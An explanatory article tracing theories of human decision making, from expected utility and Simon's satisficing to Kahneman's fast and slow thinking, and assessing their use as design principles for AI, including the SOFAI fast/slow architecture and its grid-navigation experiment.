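# Theories of Human Decision Making as Design Principles for Artificial Intelligence

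## What do theories of human decision making say?

Theories of human decision making concern how people judge what is likely and choose what to do. Some set a standard for how an ideally rational person would decide, while others describe how people decide with the time, memory and information they have. Economists, statisticians and psychologists developed these theories to understand people, and artificial intelligence researchers have since borrowed them as design principles. In *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI*, Booch, Fabiano and colleagues (2020) proposed that if researchers could find what gives people adaptability, common sense and causal reasoning, they might build the same causes into machines. Judging that proposal requires some knowledge of the psychology, which began as a challenge to a standard of rationality that people do not meet.

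### The ideal chooser

The standard is expected utility theory. A utility is a number that measures how strongly a person prefers an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by the probability that the act leads to it:

EU(act) = sum over all outcomes of [probability of the outcome given the act × utility of the outcome]

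The rational act is the one whose possible outcomes have the highest total value when each is weighted by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry while carrying an umbrella is worth 5, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whatever the weather, and leaving it yields 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three outcomes were instead worth 4, 2 and 8, the walker would rank them in the same order, but taking the umbrella would yield 4 and leaving it 4.4, so the walker should leave it. An ideal chooser therefore has to know how much better one outcome is than another, as well as which is better.

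This is a norm for choice. As a description of people it often fails, which does not settle whether people ought to follow it.

Leonard Savage, a statistician and one of the theory's founders, acknowledged that people cannot apply it in full. His *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954) illustrates the theory with a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and holds a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. Three acts and two possible states of the egg give six consequences, which anyone can compare. But taken to its conclusion, the same logic would have a person choose a single plan for their whole life, covering every contingency in advance. Savage called that "utterly ridiculous" and thought that even planning a picnic this way was beyond human power. People have to isolate small problems and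 apply the theory to those, and Savage could give no general rule for isolating them.

### Bounded rationality

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who also did early work in artificial intelligence, developed a theory about this gap. In the Nobel lecture published as *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), Simon listed what the classical model requires of people making a choice. They must know all the alternatives, know or be able to compute the consequences of each, be certain how they will value those consequences now and later, and have a single consistent measure for comparing them, however different they are. Simon had seen these conditions fail in the 1930s, in a study of public playgrounds in Milwaukee. The officials running the playgrounds could not agree how to split the money between maintenance and supervised play. Economics textbooks recommended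 spending on each until the last dollar did equal good in both, but the officials had no way to measure that good and did not agree on what a playground was for.

Bounded rationality is Simon's name for rational behaviour within the limits of people's knowledge and computing power. Its best-known mechanism is satisficing, which means searching through the options and taking the first one that meets an aspiration level, the searcher's standard for "good enough". Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) gives the example of a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price and takes the first offer that reaches it. A rational seller would rather have $25,000 than $16,000, but offers usually come one at a time, and the seller may have to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. Aspiration levels change with experience, rising when good options are plentiful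 and falling when they are scarce.

The amount of work this saves depends on the problem. Simon estimated that in chess, a sequence of sixteen moves in the middle of a game, eight by each player, allows about 10²⁴ legal variations. In the two positions he tried, a player could examine fewer than a hundred variations by looking only for a line that leads to a clearly won position and dropping any line that goes wrong.

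A second way to satisfice is to simplify the problem until the best answer can be computed. Simon and three colleagues did this for a factory that had to plan production under uncertain demand. They assumed that all its costs were quadratic, which made the optimal plan easy to calculate. The plan was optimal under that assumption and might also be satisfactory for the real factory.

### Heuristics and the errors they bring

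Simon described in general terms how people simplify. In the 1970s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman looked for particular simplifications and the errors that come with them. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes three heuristics, which are rules of thumb that ignore part of the available information. With representativeness, people judge how likely something is to belong to a class by how much it resembles a typical member. With availability, they judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. With anchoring, they start from whatever number is at hand and adjust it, usually too little.

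Tversky and Kahneman's first example is Steve, a shy and tidy man with a passion for detail, who could be a librarian or a farmer. There are far more farmers than librarians, which should affect our estimate of his occupation even though he fits the stereotype of a librarian. To test whether people take such proportions into account, Tversky and Kahneman showed participants short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers, and asked how likely each person was to be an engineer. They told some participants that the group held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others that it held 30 engineers and 70 lawyers.

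Bayes' rule is the mathematical rule for updating a probability in light of evidence. Under this rule, the odds after reading a sketch equal the starting odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence in the sketch. Everyone read the same sketches, so only the starting odds differed, at 70 to 30 for one set of participants and 30 to 70 for the other. For every sketch, the first set's final odds should have been (0.7/0.3)², or 5.44, times the second set's, but the two sets gave essentially the same answers.

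Without a sketch, people used the proportions correctly and put the probability of an engineer at 0.7 or 0.3. Tversky and Kahneman also wrote a sketch intended to contain no useful information, about "Dick", a married man of 30 with high ability whose colleagues liked him. This sketch led people in both conditions to ignore the base rate, the proportion of engineers in the group, and put the probability that Dick was an engineer at 0.5.

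Tversky and Kahneman thought such heuristics useful in general. They compared them with judging distance by how sharp an object looks, which works well until the air turns hazy. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has put more weight on the successes. He thinks a simple heuristic can give a better answer than a complicated method, especially when the world is uncertain and data are few. Behavioral Scientist's *Simple Heuristics That Make Algorithms Smart* gives the example of catching a ball. If the catcher runs so that the ball moves in a straight line at constant speed in their gaze, they will reach the landing place without calculating anything.

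Kahneman and Tversky also studied choices between gambles and published prospect theory in 1979. According to this theory, people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually their present situation, and a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size. That is why many people would turn down a coin toss that pays $110 on heads and costs $100 on tails.

### Fast and slow thinking

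By the 2000s Kahneman wanted a single account of where intuitive errors come from and why people let them pass. The framework was dual-process theory, the view that human thought has two kinds of process, one fast and automatic, the other slow and deliberate. System 1 and System 2 are the usual names for them. Kahneman (2003), in *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, characterised them roughly as follows:

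| System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|
| fast | slower |
| automatic | under deliberate control |
| effortless | effortful |
| associative: one idea calls up another | able to follow rules |
| habitual and hard to change | relatively flexible |
| runs easily alongside other tasks | serial: one thing at a time |

System 1 processes are also often emotional. Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, compares recognising a face with calculating a square root. When their mathematics teacher walks into the room, students recognise the teacher's face at once, however tired or distracted they are. If the teacher asks for the square root of 19,163 to two decimal places, no number comes to mind, and only students who know a method and make the effort to apply it will get 138.43.

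Kahneman thought effort was the most useful property in the table for telling the two kinds of process apart. People have a limited capacity for effort, so two effortful tasks interfere with each other. For example, a driver may break off a conversation at a difficult junction. Experimenters can therefore measure how much effort a task takes by having people do a second task at the same time.

The most famous illustration of dual-process theory is a puzzle by Shane Frederick. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. Nearly everyone thinks first of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The ball costs 5 cents. Kahneman reported that 47 of 93 Princeton students and 164 of 293 University of Michigan students got it wrong. According to dual-process theory, a System 1 process supplies "10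 cents", and people who get the puzzle wrong don't do the brief System 2 work that would expose the mistake. Frederick had some direct evidence that the wrong answer comes first. People who answered correctly had often written 10 cents in the margin and crossed it out next to the 5, but no one had crossed out 5 cents and written 10.

Kahneman's 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* made the distinction between System 1 and System 2 famous, but Keith Stanovich and Richard West had proposed the labels in 2000. *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) points to earlier versions of the distinction in research on reasoning and learning, and to even more in social psychology. Evans (2008) compared the lists of properties that different authors had drawn up and found them remarkably similar, though whether the properties on each list really go together is disputed. The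 names, which Booch and colleagues call "metaphors and short-hands", refer to kinds of processing rather than to two separate organs in the brain.

### Skill and self-monitoring

As people learn a skill, they move from solving a task slowly and deliberately to solving it quickly through practice. A child who spells out words letter by letter becomes an adult who cannot look at a word without reading it. According to Booch and colleagues, each problem that a person solves slowly leaves behind an example, and eventually there are enough examples for System 1 to answer directly. Kahneman treats the change as gradual, with practice making the right response come to mind more and more easily. Some tasks never become fast, such as long sums, which stay laborious for almost everyone. Fast thinking can be good thinking, as when a chess master walks past a board and announces mate in three, but its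 quality depends a good deal on practice.

People who have a quick answer and could work out a better one still have to decide whether the quick answer is good enough. They do this through metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, which involves monitoring how well the thinking is going and controlling what to do next. For example, readers are monitoring when they notice at the end of a page that they have taken nothing in, and they are exercising control when they go back and reread it.

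Kahneman thinks monitoring is often lax. He assigns it to System 2 because it takes effort, so people who are busy holding a string of digits in memory are much more likely to blurt out the first answer that occurs to them. In Frederick's data, people who answered "10 cents" without catching the error guessed that 92 percent of people would solve the problem, while those who answered "5 cents" guessed 62 percent. Both guesses were far too high, but the people who had caught their own error knew that others could make it.

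Even an accurate warning may not lead to a better answer. *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, cognitive scientist Byrd's summary of 59 studies that Andrew Meyer and Frederick published in 2023, describes experiments in which researchers told participants that 10 cents was wrong. Close to half of the online participants gave that answer again.

### How long a decision takes

Psychologists use a separate family of models, called evidence accumulation models, to describe how a single decision unfolds over time. In these models, a person takes in considerations one at a time, adds each to a running total, and acts when the total crosses a threshold. Roger Ratcliff's 1978 diffusion model is the classic version for quick judgements, such as whether a string of letters is a word. Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend extended the idea to preferences in the 1990s.

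Suppose a diner is choosing between a curry and a salad, and positive numbers favour the curry. The diner thinks of the taste (+2), then the price (−1), then having skipped lunch (+2). If the threshold is 3, the diner now orders the curry. If it is 5, the diner keeps thinking, and the next few considerations might favour the salad enough to change the outcome. In the simplest mathematical form, each step adds a constant amount in favour of the better option, plus random noise. Choices between nearly equal options therefore take longer, because the constant amount is small. People in a hurry make more mistakes because they have lowered the threshold, so noise alone can be enough to reach it. Simon's house seller also stops at a threshold, but it applies to how good a single offer is, whereas the diner's applies to how far one option is ahead of the other.

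One answer to where the threshold should be is resource rationality, the view that people should make the best use of limited time and computation. Ten seconds may be right for choosing a sandwich and a month for choosing a flat. A person should stop thinking when the expected improvement from continuing no longer exceeds the value of the time and computation it would use. The difference between the two is called the value of computation. Savage had already accepted that people should look before they leap only as far as looking is not too slow or expensive. In 1961 the economist George Stigler applied similar reasoning to buying a second-hand car, with the buyer searching until the cost of one more visit matched its likely return.

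Simon argued that when a situation is already too complicated to work out in full, estimating the costs and returns of further search is itself a hard calculation. A person with an aspiration level can do without it. Simon conceded, however, that aspiration levels that keep adapting to experience might, in the long run, lead to the same choices as an optimal search that accounts for those costs.

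## Which human abilities were machines meant to gain from these theories?

In 2020, Booch and colleagues proposed building the causes of human abilities into machines. They saw AI as a collection of narrow successes, with each system doing one kind of task, such as labelling images, and relying heavily on huge datasets and computing power. To explain the broader human abilities that these systems lacked, they drew mainly on Kahneman's account of fast and slow thinking. They reported no experiments and asked other researchers to assess whether the approach was valid. Their paper was published in 2021 among the "Blue Sky Papers" of AAAI, a major AI conference.

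### The missing abilities

The abilities machines were meant to gain included adaptability, generalisation, robustness, common sense, causal reasoning, abstraction, explainability and ethical reasoning. Generalisation means handling cases unlike those a system has learned from. *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, gives an example of how it can fail, in which a simple neural network learns to copy binary numbers. The training examples are all even, so they end in 0. Given 0011, the network typically returns 0010, because the last digit has always been 0. People who see the same few examples copy the new number correctly.

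Several of the same researchers later built SOFAI (Slow and Fast AI), an architecture with fast solvers, slow solvers and a metacognitive module that chooses between them. Among their papers on SOFAI, *Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation* (Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) added self-control and consistency to the list of abilities, and *Fast, slow, and metacognitive thinking in AI* (Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) added metacognition. The table matches the abilities with the features of human decision making that the group connected with them.

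| Ability | Feature meant to supply it |
|---|---|
| Adaptability | knowing one's own skills, reducing a skill to its general form and refitting it to a new situation |
| Generalisation | abstracting from particular experiences |
| Abstraction | attending to a few features and ignoring the rest, a System 2 process |
| Common sense | System 1's rough models of the world |
| Causal reasoning | System 1's basic grasp of causes, which System 2 builds on |
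| Robustness | explicit knowledge and reasoning |
| Explainability | System 2's deliberate reasoning (System 1 answers usually come without reasons) |
| Ethical judgement | System 2's weighing of consequences when rules or impulses conflict |
| Self-control | metacognition overriding a System 1 impulse |
| Metacognition | a rough model of one's own mind |

Some of these links are much more developed than others. For self-control, Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues describe a person who wants a large piece of cake but holds back after thinking about the effects of sugar. For robustness, Booch and colleagues only cite Marcus's view that explicit knowledge would help. No particular feature is linked to consistency.

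The meaning of adaptability also changed. In 2020 it meant carrying a skill over to a new environment, but in the 2025 paper it means recognising one's strengths and limitations and making the best use of them, as when people who lose their sight learn to read by touch. A machine could do this without being able to carry skills over to new environments, for example by learning which of its solvers to trust on a task that never changes.

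### A loose match with two kinds of AI

Booch and colleagues drew a "very loose parallel" between System 1 and machine learning. Both build imprecise and sometimes biased models from experience, and machine learning does well at tasks that people do with System 1, such as recognising what is in a picture. They matched System 2 with symbolic AI, which uses logic, search and planning to work with explicit facts and rules. These comparisons supported their preference for hybrid systems over systems made entirely of neural networks.

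Booch and colleagues acknowledged that the parallel between machine learning and System 1 fails for causality and common sense, because people's System 1 has some grasp of both and machine learning, in their view, had neither. An engineer who used machine learning in place of System 1 would therefore get the speed and the biases without two of the abilities that motivated the project.

Bonnefon and Rahwan (2020) found in *Machine Thinking, Fast and Slow* that AI developers mostly agree that machine learning corresponds to fast thinking but disagree about what corresponds to slow thinking, or System 2. Some want a symbolic component and others a modified form of machine learning. The techniques are also hard to classify as fast or slow. Training a neural network can take a very long time even if the finished network answers at once, and programs that reason by logic often use rules of thumb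 to shorten their searches. According to *Thinking Fast And Slow In Human-Centered AI*, the psychology is only a "token reference" in many AI methods, which use "fast" as a synonym for "neural".

The SOFAI researchers later distinguished fast solvers from slow ones by how they work. In the 2025 paper, a fast solver relies only on past experience, while a slow one reasons in several steps. They class a language model as fast, but they list chain of thought, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps, as a slow method. The same model can therefore count as fast or slow, depending on how it is used.

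### Ten groups of questions

Booch and colleagues set out ten groups of research questions. Several concern whether a machine needs two sets of capabilities or more, whether its slow reasoning should go one step at a time like a person's or run in parallel, and what architecture would suit it. The authors favoured many simple, independent components, following the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the roboticist Rodney Brooks.

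Other questions are about how such a machine would manage itself: what introspection would be in a machine, whether it comes in degrees, what should trigger a switch to slow thinking, and when the slow side should hand a problem back. The authors suggested three triggers for slow thinking: the fast side finds no solution, a mistake would be dangerous, or someone will need an explanation.

A machine may also face conflicts, such as when its heuristics lead to different actions or when moral theories contradict each other. Booch and colleagues asked which part of the system should detect the conflict, and whether particular moral theories belong to System 1 or System 2. They also asked what a machine should discard when it abstracts from raw data, and how it could model what other agents know and believe.

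Researchers usually score a machine learning system by how close it comes to the desired results, and a symbolic one by whether its conclusions are correct. It is unclear how to fairly score a system that switches between the two approaches.

### Earlier attempts

Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) proposed that a computer program could be a theory of human problem solving. Such a program predicts which problems a person will solve and how long each will take relative to the others. Their first example, the Logic Theorist, proved theorems in symbolic logic. A brute-force search for those proofs would have had to examine a number of possibilities hundreds or thousands of digits long. The program instead used heuristics to choose where to look, and it typically searched about fifty branches for the harder proofs.

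Newell and Simon wanted to explain how people think, so they excluded from their program anything that people could not do, such as very rapid arithmetic. They also recorded people thinking aloud as they solved problems, compared the recordings with the program's steps and revised the program where the two differed.

Their early programs were too inflexible to serve as a general theory of the mind. The National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (1997) recounts that Newell spent the following decades trying to overcome this, which led to the book *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990) and to Soar, a cognitive architecture, meaning a single framework intended to cover the whole range of human thought. ACT-R, another such architecture, can model quick judgements by recalling similar past cases and deliberate reasoning by applying rules. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues note that fast and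 slow thinking emerge from the way the components of systems like ACT-R interact. SOFAI, in contrast, has a separate part for each.

The deep learning researcher Yoshua Bengio borrowed a different feature of the mind. Bengio (2017), in *The Consciousness Prior*, started from the observation that a conscious thought contains only a few concepts, although the brain holds far more information at any moment. A prior is an assumption that a designer builds into a system before it sees any data. Bengio's assumption was that a good internal description of the world is one from which a handful of elements can make a true or useful statement. In the proposed design, one network keeps a large description, h, of the current situation, and an attention mechanism picks out a few elements to form a small "conscious state", c:

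c(now) = C(h(now), c(just before), random noise)

Noise varies what the function C selects, so the system can explore different interpretations and plans. Another network checks whether earlier thoughts fit what has happened since. Suppose the system is watching a pile of blocks at the edge of a table. Although predicting every pixel of the next image is hopeless, it may be easy to predict whether the pile will fall. Training the system on short predictions like this should push its internal description towards concepts such as "pile" and "fall".

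Bengio hoped this would give neural networks some of the advantages of symbolic facts and rules without a return to symbolic AI. The paper suggested experiments but reported none.

Marcus argued for a larger change, saying that machines need explicit knowledge and internal models of the world, combined with learning. In one test, he gave GPT-2, a language model from 2019, a text in which someone had dropped clothes off at the dry cleaners and not yet collected them. When he asked where the clothes were, the output was "at my mom's house". He predicted that systems without structured internal models would "forever resemble GPT-2".

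Marcus presented this as a reply to the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who argued in "The Bitter Lesson" that general methods using more computation have always beaten attempts to build in human knowledge. Marcus objected that Sutton's examples came from closed problems such as games and speech recognition. Language models have since learned to answer questions like the one about the dry cleaners, although their developers did not give them the explicit models Marcus had in mind. This counts against the prediction, unless training has led the networks to form such models on their own.

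Researchers still look to the human mind for AI designs. In *AI & Human Behaviour* (2025), the Behavioural Insights Team recommends adding a formal System 2 to a System 1 made of neural networks, and expects human cognition to remain "both a guide and a benchmark for AI". Some psychologists make similar proposals from other starting points. Gigerenzer, for example, wants algorithms built on simple heuristics.

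### Does the argument hold?

The argument of Booch and colleagues has four premises:

1. People have an ability that machines lack.
2. Some feature of human decision making causes that ability in people.
3. Engineers can build the feature into a machine.
4. The feature will have the same effect in the machine as in people.

If all four premises are true, the machine will gain the ability, though Booch and colleagues claimed only that it "may". The first premise described the AI of 2020 and needs rechecking for each generation of systems. Whether the third is true depends on the feature, and SOFAI shows that engineers can at least build a machine with fast and slow parts. Most of the difficulty lies in the second and fourth.

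Dual-process theory mainly explains why people make certain mistakes and how they sometimes catch them, so it supports the second premise best in the case of self-control. People hold back less when they are also keeping information in memory, which suggests that effortful monitoring normally helps restrain them.

Engineers have much less guidance on common sense. Attributing it to System 1's models of the world identifies the kind of process responsible, but an engineer still has to find out how those models form. Researchers also disagree about which system does what. Booch and colleagues credit System 1 with a basic grasp of causes, while some of the researchers whom Bonnefon and Rahwan cite expect explicit causal models to come from slow thinking. Bengio, as reported in *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence* (2022), thinks System 2 is mainly responsible for people's ability to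 generalise.

The second premise is harder to assess because Booch and colleagues relied on two popular books, Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* and Yuval Noah Harari's *Sapiens*. They gave no source for their statement that people use System 1 for about 95 percent of decisions. They took from Harari the conjecture that humans outdid other species because they could invent and share stories about things that do not exist, which let them cooperate in large numbers.

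Booch and colleagues based their account of introspection on the neuroscientist Michael Graziano's theory of consciousness. They describe "I-consciousness" as the ability to work out the steps needed to solve a problem, and "M-consciousness" as the ability to build a simplified model of one's own mind and other people's. They linked I-consciousness to System 2 and M-consciousness to System 1. One of the Graziano papers they cite is an attempt to reconcile four theories of consciousness, so the science was far from settled. They called the theories they used hypotheses, but also said that "ample evidence" supported them.

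Most of the proposal does not depend on Harari or Graziano. A machine can check its own answers without any theory of consciousness, and Ganapini and colleagues took their definition of metacognition from the psychologists John Flavell and Thomas Nelson. The proposal depends much more on Kahneman's book, the source of its division into fast and slow thinking. The book draws on decades of published experiments, but Bonnefon and Rahwan see far less consensus on dual-process thinking than on how physics or biology works.

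The fourth premise is doubtful because machines don't share people's limits. *Human Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell's article on the state of their theory in 1970, describes people as solving problems one step at a time, with a short-term memory that holds about seven symbols and a long-term memory that takes five or ten seconds to store each new one. They warned that a system without these limits might search for solutions in quite different ways. On this view, some features of slow thinking compensate for a small memory and may not help a computer.

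The limits may also produce the abilities. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020), which Bengio wrote with Anirudh Goyal, suggests that a small working memory may have led evolution to favour knowledge made of separate pieces, each relating only a few things. Knowledge in that form should be easier to recombine in new situations. If this is right, a machine with unlimited working memory could lose this advantage, and engineers should impose the limit on purpose.

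Experiments have had mixed results on whether a feature of human thinking has the same effect in machines. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Human Insights for Machine Smarts*, the psychologist Tania Lombrozo describes giving language models six tasks adapted from psychology. Prompting the models to reason step by step made them worse at three of the tasks, including recognising a face, which people also do worse after describing the face in words.

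The same article describes a neural network that the researchers Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained to use new words in combinations, as a child who learns "skip" can then skip backwards. The network did as well as people on the same tasks without a separate slow solver, so practice on the right tasks was enough for at least this kind of generalisation.

Simon and Newell recognized that the Logic Theorist showed its processes were sufficient to find proofs, but not that people find proofs in the same way. Similarly, if a machine improves when engineers add a slow solver, the improvement might come from the division into fast and slow, but it might also come from the extra computation or from knowledge that the engineers put into the solver. To tell these apart, researchers would have to compare the machine with one that has the same computation and knowledge but no such division.

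## How does a machine choose between a fast and a slow way of deciding?

A machine with a fast solver and a slow one needs a method of arbitration, a way to decide whether to accept the fast solver's answer or call the slow solver. SOFAI assigns this decision to a separate metacognitive module. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues set out the module's rules in 2025 and tested them on a program that navigates a small grid.

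Every problem goes first to a fast solver, which returns an answer and a confidence score. The slow solver runs only if the module decides that a second answer would be worth the extra time. This differs from algorithm selection, an established technique in which a program picks one solver from a collection to suit the problem, usually before any of them has run.

The module draws on three stores of information. The model of the world describes the environment and the available actions, the model of others describes any other agents, and the model of self records the system's own history. *The Role of Metacognition* (2021), an early paper by the SOFAI group, includes in that history each solver's past decisions, the rewards they brought, and the time and memory they used.

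Fabiano, Ganapini and colleagues (2025) point out in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence* that keeping the module separate from the solvers lets engineers add or remove a solver without the other solvers having to keep track of the change. They also cite brain-imaging research suggesting that metacognition is separate from processes such as perception and reasoning, although they did not set out to copy the brain.

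### The rules for accepting a fast answer

In the grid, each decision is a single move from one cell to a neighbouring one. Steps and broken rules both cost points, so rewards are nearly always negative. Once the fast solver has proposed a move, the module goes through these steps:

1. Work out how far to trust the fast solver. Trust is the smaller of two numbers: the solver's confidence in this move, and the share of its past moves that broke no rule.
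2. Accept the move at once if the path so far has earned about as much as paths usually have by this cell, and trust is higher than risk aversion. Risk aversion is a number between 0 and 1 that the researchers set to reflect how serious a mistake would be.
3. Otherwise, divide the time the slow solver usually needs by the time left. This is the expected cost. If it is above 1, there is no time for the slow solver, so accept the move.
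4. Occasionally toss a coin between the two solvers, so that the system keeps gathering experience of both. The chance of a toss is ε × (1 − risk aversion), where ε is a small number.
5. Call the slow solver if the expected gain is large enough, and otherwise accept the fast solver's move. The test is:

expected reward from the slow solver − expected reward from the proposed move ≥ expected cost − reflection

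"Reflection" is a correction based on replaying past paths. Without it, the final test roughly estimates the value of computation. The researchers compare the first two steps, which are quick, to a person's rapid, unconscious sense of whether an answer is right. They compare the remaining steps, which take more work, to the conscious examination that sometimes follows.

Because trust is the smaller of two numbers, high confidence cannot make up for a bad record. That matters because of how the solver's confidence arises. In the 2022 version of the experiment, Ganapini and colleagues calculated it as

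confidence = sigmoid((p − 0.5) / σ)

where p is how often the system has chosen this move in this cell, σ is the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of the rewards that followed, and the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Confidence is high when the system usually makes the move and the results hardly vary. A habitual move that breaks a rule every time would score very well.

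In an example with invented numbers, the program has earned −130 when it reaches a cell where paths have averaged −100. The fast solver proposes moving right with a confidence of 0.8. Trust is 0.6 because 60 percent of the solver's past moves broke no rule, and risk aversion is 0.5. Trust is high enough, but the path is going worse than usual, so the module does not accept the move yet. The slow solver usually takes 20 milliseconds and 100 remain, so it is expected to use 0.2 of the remaining time. If ε is 0.1, the chance of a coin toss is 0.05, and in this example no toss happens.

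Based on past records, the expected reward is −60 for the proposed move and −48 for the slow solver, a gain of 12 points. Fabiano and colleagues rescale the gain so that it can be compared with the cost, which is a fraction of the time left. If the rescaled gain is 0.15, it is less than the cost of 0.2, and the module would normally accept the fast solver's move. But if the reflection correction is 0.1, the gain only has to reach 0.1, so the module calls the slow solver. With 15 milliseconds left instead of 100, the expected cost would have been 1.33 and the program would have moved right without further calculation.

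A higher risk-aversion setting makes it harder for the fast solver to reach the required level of trust in step 2, makes coin tosses rarer in step 4, and gives more weight to expected penalties for broken rules in step 5.

The published version of step 2 has a flaw. It compares the reward so far with 0.95 times the average, which the researchers describe as a small tolerance for paths that are going slightly worse than usual. But when rewards are negative, a path has to be better than average to pass, because an average of −100 gives a threshold of −95. When the researchers varied the factor, the number of calls to the slow solver changed in the direction they describe, not the direction the printed rule implies, so the program they ran probably differs from the printed one.

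### Reflection and learning

Between problems, the module also runs a step called reflection, in which it replays past cases using only the slow solver and compares the results with what happened. Fabiano and colleagues ran this step after every 25 paths, using the most recent 20 percent of the stored paths. If the fast solver had made any of the moves in a path, the module kept the path up to the first of those moves and rebuilt the rest with the slow solver.

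Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues score each path by multiplying its reward by its length, so a long path with many penalties gets a very low score. The correction is then:

reflection = total of (replayed score − original score) / total size of the differences, ignoring sign

Suppose one path had a reward of −60 over 10 moves, for a score of −600, and the slow solver's version scored −300. In a second case the original scored −200 and the slow solver's version −300. The slow solver did better by 300 and worse by 100, a net gain of 200 out of a total difference of 400, so the correction is 0.5. The module will then call the slow solver more readily. The formula printed in the paper subtracts in the opposite order, which would make the module less likely to use the slow solver when it had done better. The version here matches both the paper's explanation and Fabiano and colleagues' account,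 so the printed formula is probably a mistake.

Learning is simpler. When a path reaches the goal, the module records, for each cell along it, the move, any penalty, the cell where the program landed, the time taken and the solver that chose the move. The fast solver looks up the enlarged record the next time it needs a move, without being retrained.

### A model of human choice as the slow solver

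The slow solver in the grid comes from psychology. Roe, Busemeyer and Townsend (2001), in *Multialternative Decision Field Theory*, extended evidence accumulation models to choices among three or more options. The SOFAI researchers call the result multi-attribute decision field theory, or MDFT. As in the simpler models, preferences build up over time until one crosses a threshold or time runs out. They rise and fall because attention keeps moving between the attributes of the options.

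Ganapini and colleagues illustrate the model with a student in a cafeteria. The student rates a salad 1 for taste and 5 for health, a burrito 5 and 1, and a vegetable pasta 2 and 3. At each moment the student thinks about either taste (with probability 0.55) or health (with probability 0.45). Each option then gains or loses the difference between its rating on that attribute and the average rating of the others. When the student is thinking about taste, the burrito gains 5 − (1 + 2)/2 = 3.5 and the salad loses 2.5.

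An option's new preference is 0.9 times its old preference, plus this gain or loss, minus a small fraction of the preferences for similar options. This subtraction, called lateral inhibition, is strongest between the most similar options. The table shows the student's preferences when attention happens to go to taste, health, taste and taste.

| Step | Attention | Salad | Burrito | Pasta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
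| 1 | taste | −2.5 | 3.5 | −1.0 |
| 2 | health | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| 3 | taste | −1.8 | 3.6 | −1.8 |
| 4 | taste | −4.0 | 6.8 | −2.5 |

With a threshold of 5, the student chooses the burrito at the fourth step. If the student had paid attention to health more often, they could have chosen the salad, so the same person may choose differently on different days.

Roe and colleagues designed the model to explain three ways in which people's choices depend on the other options available. One is the similarity effect, in which a new option takes buyers mainly from the option it resembles. Suppose 55 percent of buyers prefer a high-quality car to an economical one, and a second high-quality car then splits those buyers evenly with the first. Each high-quality car gets 27.5 percent, and the economical car, still at 45 percent, becomes the most popular. The model produces this effect because both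 high-quality cars do well when attention is on quality and badly when it is on economy.

The attraction effect works in the opposite direction. If the new car is slightly worse than the high-quality car in both respects, hardly anyone buys it, but the high-quality car becomes more popular. In one of Roe and colleagues' simulations, its share rose from 50 to 69 percent. Preference for the inferior car falls below zero, and the model subtracts a fraction of that negative number from the preference for the similar high-quality car, which raises it. The third effect, the compromise effect, makes a middling option more popular when people see it between two extremes.

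According to *Multialternative Decision by Sampling*, MDFT was the first model to account for all three effects at once. *Preference reversal in multiattribute choice* (2010) uses simulations to compare it with one of its later competitors, the leaky competing accumulator model.

The SOFAI group had already used MDFT to study trade-offs between personal goals and shared rules. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) gives the example of deciding whether to break the speed limit in an emergency. Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues (2022) noted that many techniques can rationally minimise rule-breaking while pursuing a goal, but they aimed to mimic human behaviour instead.

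In the grid, the options are the moves, at most eight, available from a cell. Each move has two attributes, an estimate of how good it is with all the rules in force and an estimate of how good it would be with no rules. When the path is longer than usual for that cell, the solver attends more to the second attribute, which favours reaching the goal quickly. Otherwise it attends more to avoiding penalties.

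Both estimates come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Fabiano and colleagues say that this learning takes place in an initial phase, so the slow solver starts each experiment with a good deal of knowledge about the grid, while the fast solver starts with none. Yet the SOFAI agents are supposed to discover the rules and the position of the goal for themselves. The slow solver weighs estimates that another program has already learned, without looking ahead or searching for a route.

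### The grid experiment

Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues generated ten random grids, each with a start, a goal, 18 penalised cells and four penalised directions of movement. A path lost 50 points for each violation and 4 for each move, and gained 10 for reaching the goal. A six-move path with one violation would earn −24 − 50 + 10 = −64. One move in ten went to a different cell from the intended one. The fast solver, the slow solver and SOFAI each produced 500 paths in each grid.

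The fast solver picks the move with the highest expected reward in the stored record, or a random move in a cell it has no record of. The researchers made five versions of it, which moved at random 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the time. These are the average results per path with 25 percent randomness:

| | Reward | Time (milliseconds) | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast solver alone | −452.64 | 1.32 | 12.15 |
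| Slow solver alone | −208.07 | 235.84 | 11.47 |
| SOFAI | −121.50 | 69.55 | 9.44 |

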